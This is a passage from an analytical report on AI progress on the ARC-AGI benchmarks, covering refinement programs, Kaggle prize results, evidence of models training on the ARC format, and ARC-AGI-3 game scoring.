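Three more GPT-5.2 calls then act as judges. Each judge reads the reasoning behind every attempt and picks two answers, giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The program submits the two answers with the most points. On the public puzzles, this method solved seven more of the 167 test inputs than a majority vote would have. On one input, twelve attempts gave one wrong answer and eight gave another, and the judges picked the only correct attempt. But on 17 other inputs, they passed over a correct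 answer.

Land's program cost $1.85 more than GPT-5.2 alone for each point it added. He suspects that failed calls to OpenAI's service raised the cost, because his own run on the public puzzles scored 76.1% at $19.69. His abstract also lists "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%" among standalone models, but his own table shows that this is Poetiq's result. Poetiq's program added 23 of those points.

### How soon general models caught up

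| Program | Score and cost per task | Announced | First general model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 26.0%, $3.97 | 1 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31%, $0.81 | 11 weeks |
| Berman | 29.4%, $30.40 | 16 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31%, $0.81 | 9 weeks |
| Poetiq | 54%, $30.57 | 20 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 54.2%, $15.72 | 3 weeks |
| Land | 72.9%, $38.99 | 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6%, $13.62 | 9 days |

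The two shortest delays are longer under a stricter count. GPT-5.2 Pro led Poetiq by 0.2 points, far less than one puzzle. The first general model clearly ahead of Poetiq was Claude Opus 4.6, which There's An AI For That lists at 69.2% on 5 February 2026, 11 weeks after Poetiq's announcement. Land submitted his program on 15 December and waited seven weeks for the result, so his delay was about eight weeks if counted from submission. With these two changes, all four delays are between eight and eleven weeks.

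The general models were also cheaper each time. Gemini 3 Pro beat Berman's score at about 1/37 of the cost. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting came within about a point of Poetiq's score at 1/16 of the cost.

### Early notice, or just extra spending

The delays fit ARC Prize's prediction that refinement would move "behind the API", into the service that customers pay for. Chollet and colleagues point to signs that this had already begun in 2025. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning included a check showing that an answer broke a puzzle's rules, followed by a new attempt. The company might train the model to do this or run a refinement loop on its own servers, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

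But general models would have caught up this quickly even if no company had copied a loop. Measured in log-odds, as in the previous section, their scores rose by about 0.47 a month between o3 and GPT-5.2. The table below gives the gain from each program in the same units, including a later program that Imbue tested on the public puzzles.

| Program | Model alone | With the program | Gain in log-odds |
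|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | Grok 4, 16.0% | 26.0% | 0.6 |
| Berman | Grok 4, 16.0% | 29.4% | 0.8 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Land | GPT-5.2, 52.9% | 72.9% | 0.9 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.1% | 95.1% | 1.0 |

At that rate, ordinary progress produces a gain of 0.6 to 1.0 in about six to nine weeks, which is close to the delays above. A forecaster could have predicted the catch-up from the trend in general models alone.

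Imbue's result is also evidence against the idea that newer models had absorbed the loops, since an outside loop should have added little if Gemini 3.1 Pro already did this work internally. Land expected the gap between such programs and single models to narrow, and in percentage points it did, from 23 with Poetiq's program to 7 with Imbue's. In log-odds, however, Imbue's program helped Gemini 3.1 Pro as much as Poetiq's had helped Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. This is one self-reported result near the top of the scale, where log-odds are unreliable, so it doesn't refute the idea.

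Public-set results also tend to overstate performance. The website There's An AI For That lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%, probably on the semi-private set, which is 11 points below Imbue's starting score. Confluence Labs, a startup, reports 97.9% at $11.77 a task, but that score is also on the public puzzles and may be too high for the same reason.

Overall, general models matched the programs' scores about two months later, but the programs were almost no help in predicting how cheap those scores would become. They were more useful for measuring what an existing model could do for someone willing to pay. In the week of Gemini 3 Pro's release, its default score was 23 points lower than the score a program could get from it. Forecasters watching for the first system to gain an ability should therefore allow for a well-funded user getting there a couple of months before the ability shows up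 in standard scores.

The gains are weaker evidence of general skill. Poetiq raised the score by 23 points without changing the model, and Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement programs they have seen as specific to one domain. Developers can build similar loops for other work only where something can check the answers, as tests often do for code. Someone choosing a business strategy has no solved examples to test it against.

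## Prize competitions under a fixed compute budget

The programs in the previous section cost up to $39 a puzzle. Entrants in ARC Prize's yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, get well under a dollar of computation per puzzle and can't call commercial models. The contest's best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in November 2025 to 91.25% in November 2026, when four teams passed a target of 85%. ARC Prize had said in January 2026 that solving the puzzles efficiently still needed new ideas, so the result also tests that claim.

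### What contestants can use

An entrant uploads a notebook, a file of code that Kaggle runs on its own machines. The notebook has no internet access and has to solve puzzles the entrant has never seen. In 2025, each entry got about $50 of computation, which set the limit of $0.42 a puzzle.

ARC Prize also requires entrants to release their own code for anyone to reuse, and to do so before they learn their official score on the private puzzles. Any code or method they borrow must at least be open source.

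These rules exclude GPT, Claude and other models that run only on their makers' computers. Without internet access, a notebook can't send puzzles to OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-6 Astra for entrants to upload. The model would be ineligible even if it cost a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Entrants can use models with published weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, if they fit on Kaggle's hardware.

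The spending cap of $50 per entry is meant to stop teams from raising their scores just by using more compute. At the o3 preview's top setting, a single puzzle would have cost 400 times the cap. Berman's run with Grok 4 cost 73 times the cap.

But the cap applies only while the notebook runs. Beforehand, a team can spend months and any amount of money generating practice puzzles and training a model on them. The cost per task excludes this preparation, as it does for commercial models.

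The published costs are also less precise than they look. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner cost $0.20 a task, less than half the allowance. This is probably because a notebook has to solve both the semi-private and the private puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe a contest run over all 240 puzzles, and dividing the $50 budget by 240 gives $0.21. If that is right, the $0.20 is the whole budget spread over twice as many puzzles, and the winner might have reached the same score for less.

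### How NVARC won in 2025

The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November, and 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, won with a score of 24.03%. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. On 120 puzzles, those three scores equal about 29, 20 and 15 correct answers. Nobody won the Grand Prize, which required 85%, or 102 puzzles.

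NVARC started from a language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which is small enough to run on Kaggle's machines. The team trained it on new ARC-style puzzles that a computer generated in bulk. During the contest run, NVARC used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before the model tries to solve it.

The miniature puzzle from the first section shows how test-time training can help. Typically, the program makes many altered copies of the puzzle's three examples by rotating them, reflecting them and swapping their colours. It then hides the output of one example at a time and trains the model to predict that output.

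The refinement loop in the previous section got stuck on the rule "find the coloured cell in the left column", because all three examples fit it. Many of the rotated copies don't fit that rule, because their coloured cell is on the right. The rule "fill the grid with whatever colour appears" works on every copy, so training pushes the model towards it. The program resets the model to its original weights after each puzzle.

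NVARC's model changes in response to each new puzzle, which partly answers Chollet's complaint that language models are frozen while in use. However, the model was also trained extensively on similar puzzles beforehand, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

NVIDIA says the model outperformed far larger and more expensive ones on the same benchmark. When the contest closed, this was true of commercial models used without added programs, but Pang's and Berman's programs had already scored higher. By the time ARC Prize announced the winners in early December, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had overtaken NVARC on their own. NVARC still cost less per puzzle than either, and about a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro.

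### Systems with less preparation

ARC Prize also gives awards for papers, and submissions rose from 47 to 90 in 2025. The winning papers are useful here because some of their systems had far less training than NVARC's.

First place went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC. The network keeps a draft of the answer grid and a separate set of working numbers. It repeatedly updates the working numbers and uses them to improve the draft. During training it receives corrections on its successive drafts, so it learns to improve an imperfect answer as well as to produce one from nothing. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

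CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, took third place without any earlier training. It trains a new network on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, on the theory that a short description is likely to capture the real rule. It scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, within the range Chollet and colleagues treat as noise.

Two later systems take opposite approaches. Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by pattern-matchers that they wrote, and uses no neural network. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them.

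| System | Preparation before the test | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | about 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Training on puzzles, 7 million parameters | about 8% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers, no training | 13.33% (public puzzles) |
| Cognizant's model | Training on ARC puzzles, 75 million parameters | about 17%, or 22% for eight models together |
| NVARC | A 4-billion-parameter language model and synthetic puzzles | 24.03% (private puzzles) |

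These scores come from different puzzle sets, and only NVARC's is a contest result, so small differences between them mean little. But the systems with more preparation generally scored higher, and the one that came closest to learning each puzzle from scratch solved almost none.

AlexNot and Cognizant's model are also very cheap to run. AlexNot takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than NVARC. Cognizant's model scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, and training it and running it on the set took a little over four hours in total on one NVIDIA H100 chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the total is about $13, or 3 cents for each of the 400 puzzles. Unlike almost every other cost per task, this one includes training.

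Combining systems helped too. AlexNot finishes the contest's 240 puzzles in under five minutes, so Case and Danger used the remaining time to run last year's winning program, NVARC's, which uses a quite different method. Together, the two programs scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Some of the gain over NVARC's 24.03% may come from a change of puzzles, because leaderboard scores before the deadline don't come from the private set. The combined score is still far below 85%.

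### The 2026 prizes and the first scores above 85%

For 2026, ARC Prize changed what "Grand Prize" means on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $700,000 in three parts:

| Prize | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Prizes | $275,000 | The eight highest scores, with $75,000 for first place |
| Grand Prize | $275,000 | The best write-up of a solution, judged on six equally weighted criteria |
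| Bonus Prize | $150,000 | The first eligible solution to score at least 85% |

A team could therefore win the Grand Prize with a score below 85%, or score above 85% without winning it, so readers can't tell from a 2026 Grand Prize win alone whether the team passed 85%.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit project, finished first among 3,543 teams with a score of 91.25%. That is 109.5 of 120 puzzles (a puzzle with two test inputs can earn half a point), 7.5 more than the target required. The figures come from the team's own press release, Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), which also says four teams passed 85%.

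The release treats the two big prizes as one, describing 85% as the threshold for the Grand Prize. It gives the team's winnings as $442,500. First place, the 85% bonus and the team's second place in the ARC-AGI-3 contest add up to only $240,000, so the total probably includes the Grand Prize for the write-up. But all four would total $515,000, so the team can't have received all of them in full. Another team may have passed 85% first and taken the bonus.

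The release doesn't give a cost per puzzle. ARC Prize set the target as 85% "within the Kaggle efficiency limits" but deferred the 2026 hardware limits until the contest's launch. If the budget was still about $50, Chen's system met both the 85% target and the $0.42 limit. No general model with a published cost had met both by mid-November.

### The contest on ARC-AGI-3

The second 2026 contest used ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first agent that scores 100%, $75,000 for the five best scores, and another $75,000 for entrants who are leading on 30 June and 30 September and publish their code early.

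ARC Prize (2026) ranked the June winners without giving their scores. The Duck, by Tufa Labs, came first. Tufa Labs' earlier agent, Stochastic Goose, had won a 2025 contest on a preview version of the test with 12.58%. The Duck runs Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model receives the state of the game as Python variables, writes and runs code to study it, takes an action and checks what changed. It can also view the board as a picture or zoom in on part of it. When its record of the game gets too long, the program deletes the oldest messages.

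The second and third entries, by Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, both started from ARC Prize's template and run Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The model receives pictures of recent boards and replies with its next moves, and the program keeps running notes. Reki's version also stops clicking on a type of object for the rest of a level if clicking it has never changed anything.

Making the agents more elaborate seems to have helped little. Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools made The Duck worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. Murad's program can generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but his best run had both features turned off. Murad also warned that results on the public games didn't reliably predict position on the leaderboard, which uses hidden games.

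By the final deadline, the number of teams had grown to 4,923. Chen came second, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of NVARC3, an NVIDIA team. Gerer gives only these gaps, not the scores themselves. Since NVARC3 can't have scored below zero, Chen scored at least 11.86% and the winner at least 13.26%, but both could have scored far higher.

In an uncapped commercial run the same autumn, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games through ARC Prize's standard interface. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at $26,000, enough to pay for 520 contest entries at the 2025 allowance.

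### Was the efficiency gap a scientific problem?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues said closing the accuracy gap on the grid puzzles was mostly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still required new ideas. At the time, Poetiq's program scored more than twice as high as NVARC but cost about 150 times as much per puzzle.

Accuracy kept rising without an obvious breakthrough, as predicted. By the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models that scored above 90%. The companies keep most of their training methods secret, so one of them could be using an important new idea. But it would be odd for several companies to find separate breakthroughs within a few months, and continued work on known methods is the simpler explanation.

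The claim about efficiency held up less well, at least if efficiency means cost. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached about two and a half times NVARC's score at a fifth of the cost. By November, four contest teams had passed 85% on a budget that was meant to make this very hard. I would suspect a new idea if only one team had done it, but four teams doing it in the same year suggests that they had something in common.

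Better open models are the best candidate explanation for the jump to 91%. Case and Danger's result shows that adding a new method to NVARC's program raised its score by at most a few points, so the jump probably needed a stronger starting point. Tufa Labs also credited better open models for its progress on the games. However, Gerer says only that Chen's system used open-source AI. If the team's technical paper shows that most of the gain came from a new learning method, ARC Prize's claim would be much more plausible.

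ARC Prize could also reply that the open models contained the new ideas. That defence is hard to test, because almost any improvement in AI involves some new idea. The claim would have been more useful to forecasters if ARC Prize had named a result that engineering alone couldn't produce by a given date.

If efficiency means how much practice a system needs, the contest has hardly tested the claim. No rule limits what a model learns before the notebook starts, and the open language models in these entries were trained on far more text than any person could read. CompressARC is not pretrained, so its 4% is a better guide than Chen's 91.25% to how well AI learns these puzzles from scratch. A contest that capped training data as well as computation would come much closer to measuring what Chollet defined.

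### How far the contest lags behind uncapped systems

For each of three dates, the table compares the best contest score on the private puzzles with the best uncapped score on the semi-private puzzles.

| Date | Best contest score | Best uncapped score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | 24.03% | 29.4% (Berman's program) | 5 points |
| 5 December 2025 | 24.03% | 54% (Poetiq's program) | 30 points |
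| 2 November 2026 | 91.25% | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 4 points |

The gap grew sixfold in one month of 2025 because commercial models kept improving after the contest closed. It also must shrink as both scores approach 100%. Measured in log-odds, the scale used in the section on general models, the gap was larger in November 2026 (0.6) than a year earlier (0.3).

The delay between uncapped systems and contest entries is more informative. An uncapped program first passed NVARC's score in September 2025, two months before the contest deadline. GPT-5.5 reached 85% in April 2026, about six months before the 2026 deadline, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed Chen's 91.25% in July, just under four months before it. These are maximum delays, since a team may have reached its score well before the deadline. So contestants with a tiny budget and no commercial models were at most about half a year behind the best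 systems.

The 2024 contest, which used ARC-AGI-1, shows why the delay can't be assumed to be short. The best entry rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that scores rose at nearly the same pace on a second leaderboard, which was open to commercial models and allowed 1,000 times the computation. Before the end of the year, the o3 preview far outscored the top entries on both. Spending more on computation had made little difference for months, until a new kind of model could make use of it.

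The 2025 contest results were enough to make a usable forecast for 2026. Suppose the best entry would have scored 3% at the launch in March 2025. A straight line in log-odds from there to NVARC's 24.03% reaches 93% at the 2026 deadline. Starting from 1% gives 99%, and starting from 5% gives 86%. All three lines pass the target in 2026. A forecaster who thought that passing it would require a scientific advance would probably have chosen a later date. But the extrapolation uses only two points, one of them a guess within the noise, so it could easily have been wrong.

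For timelines, the short delay is mainly evidence about how quickly an ability spreads once it exists. If other abilities follow the same pattern, forecasters shouldn't expect high prices or company secrecy to keep a new one from spreading for long. But other abilities may not follow it, because a contest entry only has to match commercial models on one kind of puzzle. A team can tune a small model to coloured grids and give up everything else the model could do, while GPT-6 Astra can also write software and answer questions about law.

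## Evidence that models had trained on the ARC format

AI companies can tune their models to coloured grids, as contest teams do, but on a far larger scale. ARC Prize believes that leading models learned the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 format in training, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence shows that at least one model knew the format, but nobody has measured how many points this added to its score. For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a set of puzzle games with a private test portion. The newest models improved much less on Witness than on ARC Prize's games.

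### How to prepare for a hidden test

A developer can prepare a model for puzzles that neither of them has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them and write out its reasoning.
3. Check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat.

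Once a model has trained on millions of puzzles, most of the hidden test puzzles will resemble ones it has practised, so it needs little or none of the on-the-spot learning that ARC is meant to measure.

Good practice puzzles are easy to produce. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) describes a generator that combines a scene, a way of picking objects and an action. For example, the scene might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it, and the rule might be to turn everything inside the rectangle green. Picking the objects above a reference object instead creates a new puzzle. The researchers checked 1,600 generated puzzles by hand and had to correct only 6.2% of them.

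Practice on the ARC format differs from training on leaked puzzles because it also helps with new puzzles of the same kind. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize says that if the private games leaked, AI companies could just train their models on them. Answers memorized that way would stop working once ARC Prize replaced the games. ARC Prize's comparison of public and semi-private scores can't detect practice on the format, because such practice raises both.

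*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This isn't cheating, since ARC Prize publishes the puzzles partly for that purpose.

### The colour code

ARC's display shows the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but a model being tested normally receives only the digits. ARC Prize's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't name the test or mention colours, yet the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

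This is unlikely to be luck. Even a model given ARC's ten colours and guessing their numbers would get both right only once in 90 tries (1/10 × 1/9), so Gemini was almost certainly trained on ARC data.

But the color code has been public since 2019, so Gemini could have picked it up from ordinary web text without Google generating any practice puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity helps models solve ARC puzzles, but say they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether it was deliberate. They still regard the rise in scores as real progress, because reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those they know.

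### Replacing the digits with punctuation

One way to estimate the effect is to change how the puzzles look without changing their logic. In a preliminary experiment, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute replaced each digit with a punctuation mark, so that 0 became "!" and 3 became "@" (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They ran GPT-5.2 at medium effort twice on each set of public evaluation puzzles.

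| Test | Score with digits (two runs) | Score with punctuation (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Scores fell by an average of 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, where the model lost about a third of its score. In log-odds, the ARC-AGI-2 fall is about 0.5, or roughly five weeks of progress at the 2025 pace. If familiarity with the digits had inflated every score by this much, correcting for it would make the date when models reached 85% only about a month later.

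The fall may overstate the effect of format training. Models have seen many more grids of digits than grids of punctuation, for reasons unrelated to ARC, so the strange symbols may account for some of the fall. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stood for a different colour, would be a better control. The fall could also understate the effect, because a model that has practised millions of ARC-like rules can still use that practice when the symbols change.

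### Intended rules and shortcuts

In their main study, Beger and colleagues tested whether models find the rule that a puzzle's designer had in mind. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 test items built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the output grid, then judged each rule by hand.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fit the examples, but it relied on digits that the designers chose arbitrarily, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

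With access to programming tools, o3 answered 75.6% of the items correctly, compared with 73% for people. But o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the human rules. If all of those were also wrong or unintended, the human share would be about the same as o3's, though that seems unlikely. People also saw the items as pictures, while the models read digits, so people had no colour numbers to exploit.

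Scores can also understate ability. When o3 received pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

These models were all much weaker than the ones that later scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The PotARCin study used newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested whether a model could use the same rule in five ways. For the miniature fill-the-grid puzzle from the first section, the five tests would be:

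- **Definition:** write a program that fills the grid.
- **Classification:** decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule.
- **Generation:** make a new example.
- **Editing:** repair an example with a wrong cell.
- **Inversion:** start from four green cells and find an input that could have produced them.

On the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the five models produced the correct output grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would pass all five about a third of the time.

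Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for a rule but failed one of the other tests. The model's wrong answer matched its program only 21% of the time, so it usually wasn't applying the rule it had written. However, each test ran in a separate conversation and mostly at low reasoning effort, which may have made the models less consistent.

On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers think these puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1's. If they were equally hard, the low scores would be strong evidence that the models depend on familiar puzzles. The normal human score is also unknown, because nobody has given people all five tests.

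Mondorf and colleagues found signs of both shortcuts and real understanding. They gave each of their 1,600 new puzzles ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the inputs correctly, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These two figures would be close if models got either all or none of a puzzle's inputs right, so models must often have used rules that worked on some inputs and failed on others.

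The researchers also found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, clustered together in the models' internal representations, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. This suggests that the models had learned reusable ideas, although these corresponded more closely to operations than to broader concepts such as "inside and outside". The study covered only models with published weights.

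### Falls between ARC versions

Another possible check is to compare a model's scores on two versions of ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares 82 approaches and reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every broad type of method. The leading commercial models don't fit this pattern well, as shown in the table, which adds the later Claude Opus 5 to the survey's figures.

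| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | First score divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best contest entries (2024 and 2025) | 55.5% | 24.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 1.1 |

A shrinking gap could mean that models reason better, but practice on the format would also shrink it, because both versions use the same grids and digits. So would the 100% ceiling on ARC-AGI-1 scores. The survey acknowledges that it can't separate better reasoning from contamination.

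The switch to games is more informative because the format changed. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on the games, although several had scored between 69% and 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Skill at grid puzzles didn't carry over straight away. But the games also require exploration and memory, so a model with real skill at grid puzzles could still have failed them.

### Claude Opus 5 on unfamiliar games

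Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format of ARC-AGI-3, and could have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning, but Anthropic hasn't given an explanation.

Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, tested Opus 5 on his Witness games that month. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by far less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3.

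In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them by playing. But in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on genre-specific data, though Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the familiar game may not have tested novelty, and that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

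### GPT-6 Astra and the larger Witness test

In September, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 17 private games. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. As on ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. These results aren't comparable with the 43.4 from July.

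| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard interface | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only 1.2 times as high on the first five Witness levels. Over all 20 levels, however, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol and finished 10 of 85 playthroughs, while Sol finished none. The four models also ranked in the same order over all 20 levels as on ARC-AGI-3.

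The early levels introduce the rules on small grids, while the later ones mostly test planning with rules the player already knows. Astra's improvement therefore seems to have carried over better in planning than in working out rules, and working out rules is closer to what ARC is meant to measure. But a failed level ends the playthrough, so the later scores also depend on the early levels. Fleet AI's own team provided the human comparison, so differences between models are better evidence than the absolute scores.

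Ning and colleagues also ran the same games with less help for the model. Their usual set-up shows the board as labelled text and lets the model keep notes on possible rules. They then replaced the labelled text with a raw 64-by-64 grid, the format ARC-AGI-3 uses. The last set-up also removed the notes and other support, leaving a minimal interface similar to ARC-AGI-3's.

| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5's score as a multiple |
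|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled board and notes | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Raw grid and notes | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Minimal interface | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

The rules of the games were identical in all three set-ups, yet Opus 5's relative lead grew as the interface became more like ARC-AGI-3's. A good part of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably came from skill at reading raw grids and managing without support. This skill carried over to games with new rules, but discovering rules is a different skill and remained hard for Opus 5. When the researchers told it the rules of eight other games, its score on their first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8.

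### Whether practice builds general skill

Training on one format may still teach models a skill that transfers, as it can when people practise one kind of problem. Ning compared ARC-AGI-3 with early coding tests such as HumanEval. Models saturated those tests first, then faced more varied competitions, and now work as coding agents. If progress on interactive games follows the same path, a high score on one format could mark an early stage of a broader ability.

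Ning's team tested for this kind of transfer by training Qwen3.8-27B on 22 Witness games with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving levels. On the 17 private games, whose rules never appeared in training, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of rule-finding (95% confidence interval: 2.1 to 6.2). The gains were clearest in breaking ciphers (4.8 points) and choosing informative experiments (2.3 points). A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't improve even on the training games.

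So practice on puzzle games can build some transferable skill, but the measured effect is small. Larger models might transfer more because they have more relevant knowledge to build on, or less if they already have most of the skill that such games teach.

An AI company could test this most directly by training two copies of a leading model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing them on ARC and on unrelated tasks that also require learning new rules. If the copies differed only on ARC, the extra points would be almost no evidence of better general skill acquisition. If the copy trained on the puzzles also did much better on the other tasks, forecasters could discount the ARC gains less.

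Outside researchers can't run that experiment, but they could keep several private tests in different formats and give them to each new model. Narrow training would produce large gains on the published format and small ones on the private tests, while better general skill would raise scores on all of them by similar amounts. Witness is one such test, and its results so far fall between these two patterns. Scores from the first day of a new ARC format would also be useful, because developers would have had no chance to train models on it.

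## How ARC-AGI-3 is scored and how fast scores rose in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 was a new format when it launched in March 2026, and the leading models scored 0.5% or less. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the Standard harness, the common interface through which ARC Prize tests every model. Most of the rise came after 1 June, when scores rose about three times as fast as ARC-AGI-2 scores did in 2025. The scoring rules make progress look more sudden than it was, because they give almost no credit to a model that finishes only the easy levels or needs far more moves than a person.

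### A game as the player meets it

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that says it is playing a game and its goal is to win. Human testers got the same prompt. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

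In the public game ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map to a matching object and has to change the symbol on the way, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the later complications. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Level 3 adds something that changes the symbol's colour. On level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol moves around, so the player has to time the contact. In ARC Prize's tests, six of the thirteen people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

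Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and in the game ls20, random key presses win it about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize required that a million steps of random play fail to solve the later levels. It also avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different, it checked whether a single program for two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate ones. If so, the games were probably too similar.

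ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. A public score is therefore a poor predictor of a model's rank on the official list.

### How moves become a score

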